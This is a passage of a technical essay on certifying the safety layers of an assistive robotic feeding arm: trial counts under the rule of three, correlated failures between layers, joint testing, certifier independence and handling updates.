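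**Authorisation.** The assessor can reuse the harmless planted errors from the experiment proposed earlier, such as a safe sauce that counts as forbidden for one meal. Sessions should last as long as real meals, because Anthropic's testers seemed to catch fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. To support a 95% catch rate, the layer must stop all of 59 planted errors. With one error in every 20 bites, this takes 1,180 bites, or about 30 meals. The assessor should report misses and false stops both for the automatic checks alone and for the checks combined with the user's decision, since a later update may change only one of them.

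Paired cases make these tests more informative. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping a scene the same and changing only the fact that matters. In one of their examples, a lamp's cord either does or doesn't loop through the handle of a glass pitcher. For the feeding arm, two plates could look almost alike, one with gravy and one with satay sauce. A check that stops the action in both cases or in neither isn't using the relevant fact.

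The assessor also has to confirm that the arm carries out the action the user approved. Tsai and colleagues point out that an observation may be out of date by the time the robot acts on it, and that the motion may differ from the prediction. So the arm should record the approved item, path and time, and the assessor should compare them with the motor log. The assessor can also turn the plate after approval, move the mannequin's head, delay the command or replay an old permission, each of which should make the permission lapse.

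**Physical control.** Most tests of this layer can use a mannequin with force sensors in its face instead of human participants. The assessor measures peak force, stopping time and stopping distance at every permitted speed, from several directions, and with the arm both folded and extended. The assessor reports the worst result as well as the average.

The assessor then injects faults. The force sensor sticks at zero, drifts or comes unplugged. The watchdog freezes, commands arrive late, or the software above reports "stabbing" while the fork is at the lips. The assessor also cuts the power at each stage of the bite and measures how far the arm sags. Testing six faults at five stages, ten times each, takes 300 runs. If a run takes 30 seconds, the whole set takes two and a half hours, which is short enough that testing only a handful of cases is hard to justify.

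### The rule of three

Suppose a layer fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that still fits a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good once *n* passes about 30.

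| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed (exact) | Rule of three | Forty-bite meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 750 |

A single failure raises the requirement. To support 1 in 1,000 after one failure, the assessor needs about 4,700 trials in all.

A small sample therefore can't rule out a high failure rate. After ten clean approvals, the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%, according to *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when AI agents may stop asking permission. That figure is the highest rate the data can't exclude, not the chance that the next action will fail. Even if none of the 137 bites in the Washington arm's campus trial hurt anyone, the trial would support only the claim that the injury rate is below about 2.2% per bite.

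Only bites that could expose a miss count towards these totals, so a bite of plain chicken doesn't count as a trial of the allergy check. How often a person experiences a failure also depends on how many bites they eat. At 120 bites a day, a 1-in-1,000 failure would occur about every eight days, and a 1-in-10,000 failure about every twelve weeks.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that trials in which a person reviews each action measure the failure rate with review, but the operator needs the rate without it. For example, meals without failures are weak evidence that the auto-continue setting is safe if the user approved every bite.

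### Why 3,000 bites may not be 3,000 trials

If a user's tremor disrupts the eye tracker, it will do so at every meal, so her hundredth bite adds less information than a new user's first. Repeated trials of a model can add even less. If the model mistakes a photograph of satay sauce for gravy and its settings make it answer the same way each time, showing it that photograph 3,000 times counts as one trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, notes that robot trials may also be correlated because of shared equipment, shared operators and continuous running.

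*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, recorded no events of one kind in 141 trials. Treating the trials as independent gave an upper bound of 2.65% on their rate. But the trials came from nine set-ups, and the design fixed the outcome within each one. Counting set-ups instead of trials raised the bound to about 30%.

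For cases in between, statisticians use an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of bites per user, and ρ measures how alike one user's bites are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). Suppose 30 users eat 100 bites each, with ρ = 0.05. The 3,000 bites are then worth about 504, and a clean record supports a rate below 0.6% rather than 0.1%. More meals with the same people hardly help. However long those 30 users keep eating, the effective number can't pass 30/0.05 = 600. Reaching 3,000 would take about 180 users at 100 bites each. (The formula is an approximation, and with no failures in the data the assessor has to take ρ from other studies.)

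The same arithmetic applies to subgroups. Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that nobody in a trial had, and also apply it to separate age groups and sexes, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If only three of the 30 users steer with a mouth joystick, the certificate can include almost no evidence about mouth joysticks.

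### What proof and analysis can add

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those no tester thought of, but only for software simple enough to analyse. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) therefore splits a robot's software into a large model that handles perception and planning and a small safety module that produces the final action. Verification covers only the small module, and identifies the input regions where the module is guaranteed to meet the safety specification.

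Combining a proof with physical trials would suit the feeding arm's force limiter. An assessor could prove that the limiter never permits a command above the limit when the force reading is correct, then use trials to test the proof's assumptions, such as that the sensor is accurate and the brakes work. A proof would add much less to the intent layer, because nobody can write a formula for which food the user wanted.

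Even for physical control, enforcement may not be the weak point. Tsai and colleagues describe 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images and makes a four-legged robot obey them. Its remaining failures all came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

Earlier evidence can also reduce the number of new trials needed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that when a study has seen no failures, analysts should combine the data with what they already know, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". If records from an almost identical force limiter justified treating the new one as though it had already passed 1,000 independent trials, the assessor would need about 2,000 more to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. But a maker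 could secure a pass by starting with an overly optimistic assumption, so the certifier should choose the starting assumption and publish the result with and without it.

### Who should do the certifying?

A certifier that depends on the maker's goodwill has a reason to pass weak layers. Makers can still pay for certification, but they should do so through a common fund. A third party should assign the assessor, and the fee should be the same whether the assessor grants or refuses the certificate.

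The certifier also needs access to the raw logs, so it can check whether the maker left out bad sessions. It needs the exact version of every model to confirm that the tested device is the one on sale. Its test cases should be its own, kept secret and regularly replaced, because developers can tune a food recogniser to a known set of plates. It also needs the power to refuse a certificate, publish the refusal and suspend a certificate later. If refusals stay private, a maker can go from one certifier to the next until one agrees.

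Trade secrets are a manageable obstacle, because the certifier can examine source code and training records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the contract, the conditions, the version numbers and the rates of misses and false stops. A general model that runs on another company's servers is harder to certify. If that company won't allow inspection, the certifier can test the model only from outside, which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to give very low confidence. They recommend putting a simple, well-tested guard around such a component. The supplier must at least promise not to change the model without notice, because a change could invalidate the certificate without anyone knowing.

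Some layers cost more to certify than others. Running 3,000 trials of 30 seconds each on a mannequin takes 25 hours. Testing the intent layer with 30 users for six meals each requires observing 180 meals and paying for recruitment, transport and carers' time. A small company could spend more on that than on developing the arm, and then abandon the arm or raise its price beyond what users can pay. Publicly funded test centres, with a standing panel of paid volunteers who have relevant impairments, would spread the expense.

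Some user groups are too small to supply enough test users. If only 40 people control an arm with a particular implant, a certifier can't recruit 180 of them. Excluding them from certification would deny them the device or leave them with an unassessed one. The certifier could instead issue a certificate for one named person, based on data from her own meals, with the wide uncertainty stated and a carer nearby at first. Several makers could also pool their logs. The physical-control layer depends less on the user's impairment, so extensive mannequin testing can give even the smallest group strong protection against excess force, though not against being fed the wrong food.

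### The 2026 proposals

Three proposals from 2026 directly address this problem, but nobody has yet shown that any of them reduces failures. The most developed comes from Wybe Labs, a company that sells governance tools for autonomous systems and discloses this interest. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose certifying the AI model, then the whole robot, and then one robot's permission to do one kind of task at one site. These are levels of assembly, so they don't correspond to the intent, authorisation and physical-control layers. A robot could pass all three without anyone measuring how often its allergy check misses a risk.

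Some assessors would also be less independent than others. An accredited outside body would assess the robot, but an AI laboratory could run the model's benchmark, and the site's operator would grant the final permission. A laboratory that sells the model and a care home that wants to save on staff both benefit if the system passes.

ARC's thresholds require too few supervised hours to show that a robot meets its intervention limit. To earn more autonomy in a care home, a robot that works near residents would need 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot with one intervention would pass, but by the same statistics as the rule of three, its true rate could be nearly five times the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.25 per 100 hours would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. Eide and Holt describe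 the values as proposals that should be revised using deployment data.

ARC also sets permanent limits on what a device may do. Physical assistance, which probably includes feeding, would always require live supervision, and evidence from an institution wouldn't support use in a private home. The caution about homes is sensible, because a damaged camera mount and a shiny forehead caused much trouble outside the laboratory. But a permanent supervision rule would prevent a user from ever eating unsupervised with the device, however good the device's record was.

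The wheelchair-transfer profile in CRAB-H comes closer to certifying separate protections. It has pass marks for force, falls, distress, positioning and consent, and failing any one of them prevents certification. The force mark, for example, requires the robot to stop if an unexpected force exceeds 50 N and to respond within 200 milliseconds. Eide and Holt use the rule of three and acknowledge that 20 transfers without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14%.

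Some of their pass marks need more trials to verify than the profile requires. The profile allows no missed falls but requires as few as 15 simulated falls, and a system that catches all 15 could still miss 18% of falls. It also allows fewer than one needless interruption in 100 transfers, which 20 transfers can't establish. No robot has gone through the procedure. The paper presents its one figure for agreement between assessors as a supposition, but its limitations section attributes such figures to a pilot study, so a reader can't rely on it.

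Kim and colleagues, from two US universities, Amazon and NVIDIA, propose an architecture rather than a certificate. A monitoring layer assesses risk, a "decision gate" screens plans, and an "action gate" constrains the motor commands. The gates correspond well to authorisation and physical control. Every command must pass through the gates before reaching the motors, and engineers should be able to test, replace and update each part separately. Such a robot would be much easier to assess than one with a single learned controller. The paper gives worked examples but no experiments.

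One of those examples also shows a drawback of making the layers cooperate. A robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep the pan a metre from the child. That is probably safer than stopping with a hot pan in mid-air, but the decision gate's approval now depends on what the action gate can do, so replacing the action gate would affect both certificates.

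### When an update voids the certificate

Bensalem and colleagues note that if a maker replaces a language model, the wording of the contracts can stay the same, but all the probabilities must be measured again. Repeating every test after every update would be prohibitively expensive and could delay repairs that users need. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes that each piece of evidence include the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and a list of its dependencies. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part.

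| Change to the feeding arm | Tests to repeat | Evidence that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| New food-recognition model | Intent accuracy and calibration; allergy check, if it uses the model | Forces, stopping time, loss of power |
| New fork | Contact forces, stopping, false stops while chewing | Gaze selection |
| New wording on the approval screen | The user's misses and false stops | Automatic checks tested alone |
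| Meals in restaurants as well as at home | Every camera-based check, in the new light | Forces and loss of power |
| The user's head control gets worse | Her own selections and her use of the switch | Other users' results |

The scheme works only if the list of dependencies is complete. An update to the screen's software might slow the program that reads the head switch, a dependency few people would think to list. A short test of the whole layer after every update would reveal some unlisted dependencies. Srivastava has not tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

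An assessor can save time on a new recognition model by running the old and new versions on the same recorded plates. For matched trials like these, *Physical AI* recommends a test that uses only the cases where the two versions differ. If the new model catches ten allergens that the old one missed but misses four that the old one caught, the difference could easily be due to chance. The four new misses still need investigation, because users may have learned to trust the old model with those foods.

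For systems that change constantly, Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, suggest approving a range of permitted changes in advance, which they compare to the FDA's plans for predetermined changes. They would also monitor the device for drift away from its certified behaviour. They would confirm a single bad reading before acting on it, since it may be a sensor fault, and add every confirmed failure to the next set of tests. If the surroundings have changed but the device hasn't, they would respond with new tests or new operating conditions rather than a penalty.

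Eide and Holt also propose a process for restoring a device's autonomy after suspension. A person would first confirm every consequential action, then supervise a trial period, and autonomy would be restored only after an audit of what went wrong. They argue that without such a process, operators have a reason to hide faults. They have no data yet on how well any of this works, or on where to set the alarm thresholds.

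Withdrawing a certificate is also different from stopping the machine. A robot that is moving a patient between bed and wheelchair should bring the patient to a supported position before it stops. The same reasoning applies when a user would be without the machine for days. If the feeding arm's recogniser loses its certificate on a Friday evening, the supplier could switch off automatic selection and let the user steer the fork herself in a slower mode, with the certified force limit still working. A certifier that suspends the whole arm should first make sure someone can help her eat that weekend.

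## How should the layers be tested together?

Suppose three layers of the feeding arm can each stop the same error, and an assessor tests each layer separately on 30 planted errors. No layer misses any. Each result supports a miss rate of at most 10%, and multiplying the three rates gives 0.1% if the layers miss errors independently. To show 0.1% without assuming independence, the assessor would have to run the assembled arm on about 3,000 planted errors, instead of the 90 used in the separate tests, without one getting past all three layers.

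Companies rely on this kind of multiplication. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a self-driving car with one system that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar (laser ranging). According to the company, tens of thousands of hours of data are enough to validate each system, compared with hundreds of millions for a car that merges its sensor data first. Two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 multiply to 1 in 100 million only if the systems fail independently.

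*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for a weaker condition, that the joint miss rate may be up to *c* times the product of the individual rates. It acknowledges that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but predicts that they will make different mistakes, with the camera missing an obstacle and the lidar reporting one that isn't there. If *c* were 10 for the feeding arm, each layer would need a miss rate of 4.6%, which takes about 65 trials without a miss to show. But *c* would be 100 if the layers always missed together, and the assessor can only measure it by running them on the same cases.

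Experiments with image recognition give little reason to assume that *c* is small. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on simple image sets, varying their training data and design. Even between the most different networks, the correlation of errors was close to 0.60. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% of cases would both miss the same 6.4% of cases. Special training removed the correlation but made the individual networks worse.

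Assessors can also combine separate tests without assuming independence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, showed that if every test is clean, the system's failure rate *q* satisfies

$$q \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N_{\min}}$$

where 1 − α is the confidence level. To find *N*<sub>min</sub>, the assessor lists each set of components whose combined failure would defeat the system, adds up the tests for each set, and takes the smallest total. The three layers had 90 tests in all, so the bound at 95% confidence is 3/90, or 3.3%. In the worst case the layers share one fault and always miss together, and each of the 90 tests was a chance to expose it. This requires 90 different cases. If all three layers faced the same 30, the bound would be 10%.

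Reaching 0.1% this way takes 1,000 failure-free tests per layer, so it saves nothing over testing the assembled arm. Testing layers separately helps when makers can't bring them together, as at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where hardware for only one component was available. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows how to divide a fixed number of tests between layers. If two layers back each other up and a third has no backup, half the tests should go to the third.

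An assessor may still believe that the layers are probably independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* starts from the assessor's probability that two channels do no worse than independent ones. As a simple illustration, if the assessor is 90% sure that the three layers do no worse than independent ones, and otherwise assumes the worst, the average joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.09%. The 10% doubt contributes 1 percentage point of that rate.

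### The joint test, step by step

The assessor first combines the makers' parts lists and marks everything that more than one layer uses, including sensors, AI models, training data, suppliers, power, networks and people. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* groups nuclear components by shared function, hardware, software and manufacturer. In its case study, where all copies ran the same software, one group received a beta factor of 0.57 for software and 0.12 for hardware. *ALFRED* (2021) describes a cautious way to include shared parts in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes. If a program depends on a memory chip, every fault in the chip counts as a possible cause of every failure in the program. The feeding arm's list would include its camera, laptop, battery and user, and the caregiver who sets it up.

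The assessor then checks that something supports each assumption in the layer contracts. In the sample contracts, the intent layer assumes that every food on the plate is on the recogniser's list, and the authorisation layer assumes that someone checked the camera's alignment before the meal. No other layer guarantees either assumption, so each needs an automatic check or a named person to confirm it. The assembled arm's operating conditions are limited to those that all three contracts cover: adults who can hold their gaze for one second, eating solid food indoors for up to an hour, with the arm fixed to something stationary.

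As Rushby (2001) argues in *Modular Certification*, the contracts must also cover what happens when a neighbouring layer has failed. If the arm's planning software crashes, the force limiter must keep working from its own measurements without waiting for a reply. Rushby also wants evidence that one layer's failure won't set off a chain of failures.

Some hazards pass between components that have no designed connection. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres could disintegrate and pierce the fuel tanks in the wings. The feeding arm might move between the eye tracker and the user's face, cutting off the intent layer's gaze data just as the fork approached, and testing the eye tracker alone would not reveal this.

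Next, the assessor introduces one fault at a time at each shared point, for example by tilting the camera, freezing its picture, overloading the laptop or lowering the battery voltage. The assessor records which layers stop working and whether the arm detects the fault. Feng and colleagues also recommend measuring how often and how quickly a robot recovers. If one fault disables every layer that guards against a serious hazard, the maker should change the design before anyone runs thousands of trials.

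Fault injection shows that layers can fail together, but not how often they do. To measure how often, the assessor plants errors that every layer in a set should catch and records whether each layer catches each error. With a mannequin in the user's place, the system must log each block and continue, so that the remaining layers are tested on the same error. If the user is one of the checks, she should give her answer before she learns what the software decided.

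*Silent Failures in Physical AI* lists what such a record should contain: the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the rules in force, the evidence, the decision, and any fallback action. The assessor also needs the time of each verdict. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses underground experiments at the LHC particle collider, notes that a fully independent barrier can still be inadequate if it acts too late. If the arm needs 2 cm to stop, a verdict that arrives when the fork is 1 cm from the user's cheek counts as a miss.

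All the layers have to run on the same errors, because testing them in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give an example in which three components each fail 40% of the time and every pair has the same joint results. By their figures, all three could fail together anywhere from 13% to 27% of the time. They also warn against estimating that rate with a statistical model of how failures are related, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong answer.

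### Two arms with the same certificates

Suppose the user approves a bite, then turns her head to answer a friend before the arm moves. All three layers can stop the bite. The intent layer withdraws the request when she looks away, the authorisation layer cancels the permission when her head moves 2 cm, and the physical-control layer stops the fork if its path no longer ends at a face.

Design A uses one camera for all three checks. Design B uses an infrared eye tracker for the first, the camera for the second, and a distance sensor on the fork for the third. The assessor and a group of users have agreed in advance that at most 0.5% of these unwanted bites may get past all three layers. The assessor then replays 3,000 head turns, recorded from many people, on a mannequin with a motorised head and artificial eyes. At 30 seconds each, this takes 25 hours per design. The counts below are invented.

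| Result in 3,000 head turns | Design A, one camera | Design B, three sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the intent layer | 300 (10%) | 300 (10%) |
| Missed by the authorisation layer | 300 (10%) | 300 (10%) |
| Missed by the physical-control layer | 300 (10%) | 300 (10%) |
| Stopped only by the physical-control layer | 30 | 27 |
| Missed by all three | 120 (4.0%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| 95% interval for the joint miss rate | 3.3% to 4.8% | 0.02% to 0.29% |

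The two designs would receive identical layer certificates for this hazard, and multiplying the layers' scores predicts three joint misses for each design. But only design B meets the 0.5% limit. If the user eats 120 bites a day and turns away after approving one in 50, an unwanted bite would get past all the layers about every 10 days with design A and every 14 months with design B. The confidence intervals treat each head turn as a separate case, so they should be wider if many of the recordings come from the same people.

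The results for Design B don't support a claim of 0.1%, because its interval extends to 0.29%. An arm with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a joint miss, so a maker who wants to claim 0.1% needs either a considerably better arm or many more trials. Assessors of other safety systems run tests on this scale. For example, Sizewell B's protection system was tested in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

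Suppose 110 of design A's joint misses happened with a bright window behind the user. Its maker could add a light sensor that keeps the arm from starting in those conditions, or replace one of the camera checks. The assessor would then need new recordings, because the maker would have chosen the fix to suit these failures.

Design B may be more annoying to use, because its layers are less likely to make false stops on the same bites. If each layer wrongly stops 2% of wanted bites and these mistakes are independent, design B would block 5.9% of wanted bites, while design A might block only 3%. The joint test should therefore include ordinary bites, and the certificate should state both rates.

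### Who signs for the whole arm?

One organisation has to be responsible for the assembled arm, normally the company that assembles and sells it. That organisation signs the claim that the arm is safe for stated users and places, and the independent assessor signs that the evidence supports the claim. The maker of one layer can't sign for the whole arm because it doesn't control the other layers.

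The FDA order for insulin controllers shows how this can work when several companies are involved. The controller's maker must set specifications for the sensors, the pumps and the device that runs the controller. It must also have a process for sharing its interface specification and checking that connected devices implement it correctly. The maker of a feeding arm could do the same for users' own phones. For instance, it could require that pop-ups never cover the stop button, since pop-ups kept covering the app in one of the Washington trials.

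If a clinic buys three certified layers and connects them itself, nobody has taken responsibility for the combination. The arm should count as uncertified until the clinic or someone else does so and arranges the joint test.

The certificates can be linked by a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend safety cases as a basis for deciding whether to allow a system into service, and as something outsiders can challenge. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* is one method for building a safety case for a whole system. It works alongside AMLAS, the centre's method for machine-learning components. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the same centre, covers privacy and equity as well as safety. An equity claim for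 the feeding arm might be that it works as well for people who use a mouth joystick as for people who use gaze.

For the turned head, design B's safety case would need at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each layer meets its contract | The three layer certificates |
| The contracts' assumptions hold in the user's home | Light sensor, morning checks, the caregiver's set-up record |
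| The layers rarely miss the same head turn | Three joint misses in 3,000 trials |
| No single shared fault disables all three unnoticed | The fault-injection results |
| Someone will notice if the arm gets worse | The logs and the reporting plan |

Design A could provide equally good layer certificates, but it has no evidence for the third claim.

The makers also have to disclose enough for the assessor to find the shared parts. Each should list its exact AI models, the base models behind them, the main sources of training data, and its sensors, chips, software libraries and cloud services. It should also state how much time and power its layer needs and how it behaves after each kind of fault. The assessor can compare the lists in confidence and tell the makers only where the lists overlap.

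The assessor needs to know exactly which model each layer uses, as well as who supplied it. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one software agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one failed. Their failures were less closely linked when they used different models, but choosing models from different companies made no significant further difference. Two makers might unknowingly license the same model from different resellers, and the assessor could not tell this from the suppliers' names.

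### After approval

Even 3,000 recorded head turns can't represent every home, so the arm should keep recording each layer's decisions after sale. The most useful events are near misses, in which only one layer stopped a harmful action. With design B, the physical-control layer alone stopped a harmful action in 27 of the head turns, while in 3 the action got past all three layers.

If 100 people used the arm, they would turn away about 1,680 times a week, which should produce around 15 of these near misses and 1.7 joint misses. If a faulty update doubled both rates, 30 near misses would stand out within a week, while three or four joint misses could easily be chance. But the log can't be used to tell whether a stop was right. The arm could prompt the user to rate a sample of stops, with one press for "right" and two for "wrong".

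Several makers may need the same log to trace a fault. The FDA therefore requires an insulin pump's log to stay accessible long enough for audits and for sharing information with the makers of connected devices. The agency can also require controller makers to collect data after sale to detect rare harms.

Someone eating alone at home may be the only witness to a failure. The FDA's controller order also counts unreported malfunctions as a risk, and reporting is harder for someone who can't easily type or make a phone call. The feeding arm's user should be able to use the switch she already has to report a problem. Doing so would save the last few minutes of logs, and she could add details later by voice or with help. She also needs a way to report problems when the arm's screen has failed.

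The person using the arm shouldn't have to work out which layer was at fault. Every report should go to one contact, with a copy to the certifier so that a maker can't quietly dismiss it. She also shouldn't lose the use of the arm for reporting a minor fault, or she will have a good reason not to report it.

The certifier should set the triggers for action before the arm goes on sale. For design B, they might look like this:

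| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury | Suspend the function involved on every arm |
| More than 27 near misses in a week, when 15 is normal | Investigate, repeat the joint test, and withdraw the certificate if the arm fails |
| Someone finds a shared part that was missing from the list | Repeat the tests it could affect |
| Caregivers skip the camera check at one meal in five | Automate the check or narrow the certificate |
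| A maker stops repairing its layer or answering reports | Set an end date and help users find a replacement |

Updates need their own precautions. Bloomfield and Rushby count the way suppliers distribute updates as one of a system's risks, and cite the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, when a faulty security update disabled computers around the world. If the supplier sends each update to a few arms first, a faulty one won't leave every user without a meal at the same time.

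### Does joint testing defeat the purpose of separate certificates?

Separate certificates avoid repeated work. Rushby explains that a supplier could build the argument for its component once and reuse it in several aircraft, while an aircraft maker could switch suppliers by redoing only the argument for how the parts fit together. Joint testing seems to remove this benefit. If each of the arm's three layers comes in four versions, there are 64 combinations, and testing each for 25 hours takes 1,600 hours for one hazard.

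Regulators and researchers haven't solved the problem of combining evidence about each layer into assurance for the whole system. Rushby wrote in *Compositional Certification* that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed assembling a system's assurance from its parts, although aviation had some limited arrangements for reusable software. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) finds that separate targets for redundant channels in a car could reduce testing, but combining the results into confidence in the whole system may be hard.

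The objection is strongest if a maker must sell every combination. A maker can avoid most of the cost by approving only a few named combinations, as under the FDA's controller rules. The joint test also doesn't repeat all the tests behind each layer's certificate. If 30 users have already eaten 180 meals to test the intent layer, they don't have to repeat those meals when the arm gets a new force limiter. The joint test covers the connections between layers, the parts they share, and the hazards that more than one layer can stop.

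Stored verdicts save more work when a layer is updated. If the maker of design B's intent layer releases new software, the assessor can run that layer alone on the recordings of the 3,000 head turns and compare its misses with the other layers' stored verdicts. The old intent layer caught 27 of the 30 head turns that both other layers missed. Suppose the new version misses 200 head turns instead of 300, but 25 of them are among those 30. It is better by itself, but it would raise the arm's joint miss rate from 0.1% to 0.8%, above the limit.

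A replay works only if the new version uses the same sensors and doesn't change what the user or the other layers do. The certifier also needs to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly, as it does with its other test cases.

A change can be handled within one layer if it affects nothing on the shared list and the layer still meets its contract, including its timing and its behaviour after a fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit their certificates to the tasks, model versions and arrangement of components they tested, so a newer model needs new evidence even if it is more capable.

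| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New casing for the head switch | The switch alone |
| New force-limiter software, with the same sensor and separate power supply | The physical-control layer, then a short check of its connections |
| New gaze software for the same eye tracker | The intent layer, then a replay against stored verdicts |
| New camera | All the layers that use it, together |
| The allergy check adopts the food recogniser's model | Both layers together, on the same foods |
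| Two layers move onto one computer | The whole arm, starting with fault injection |
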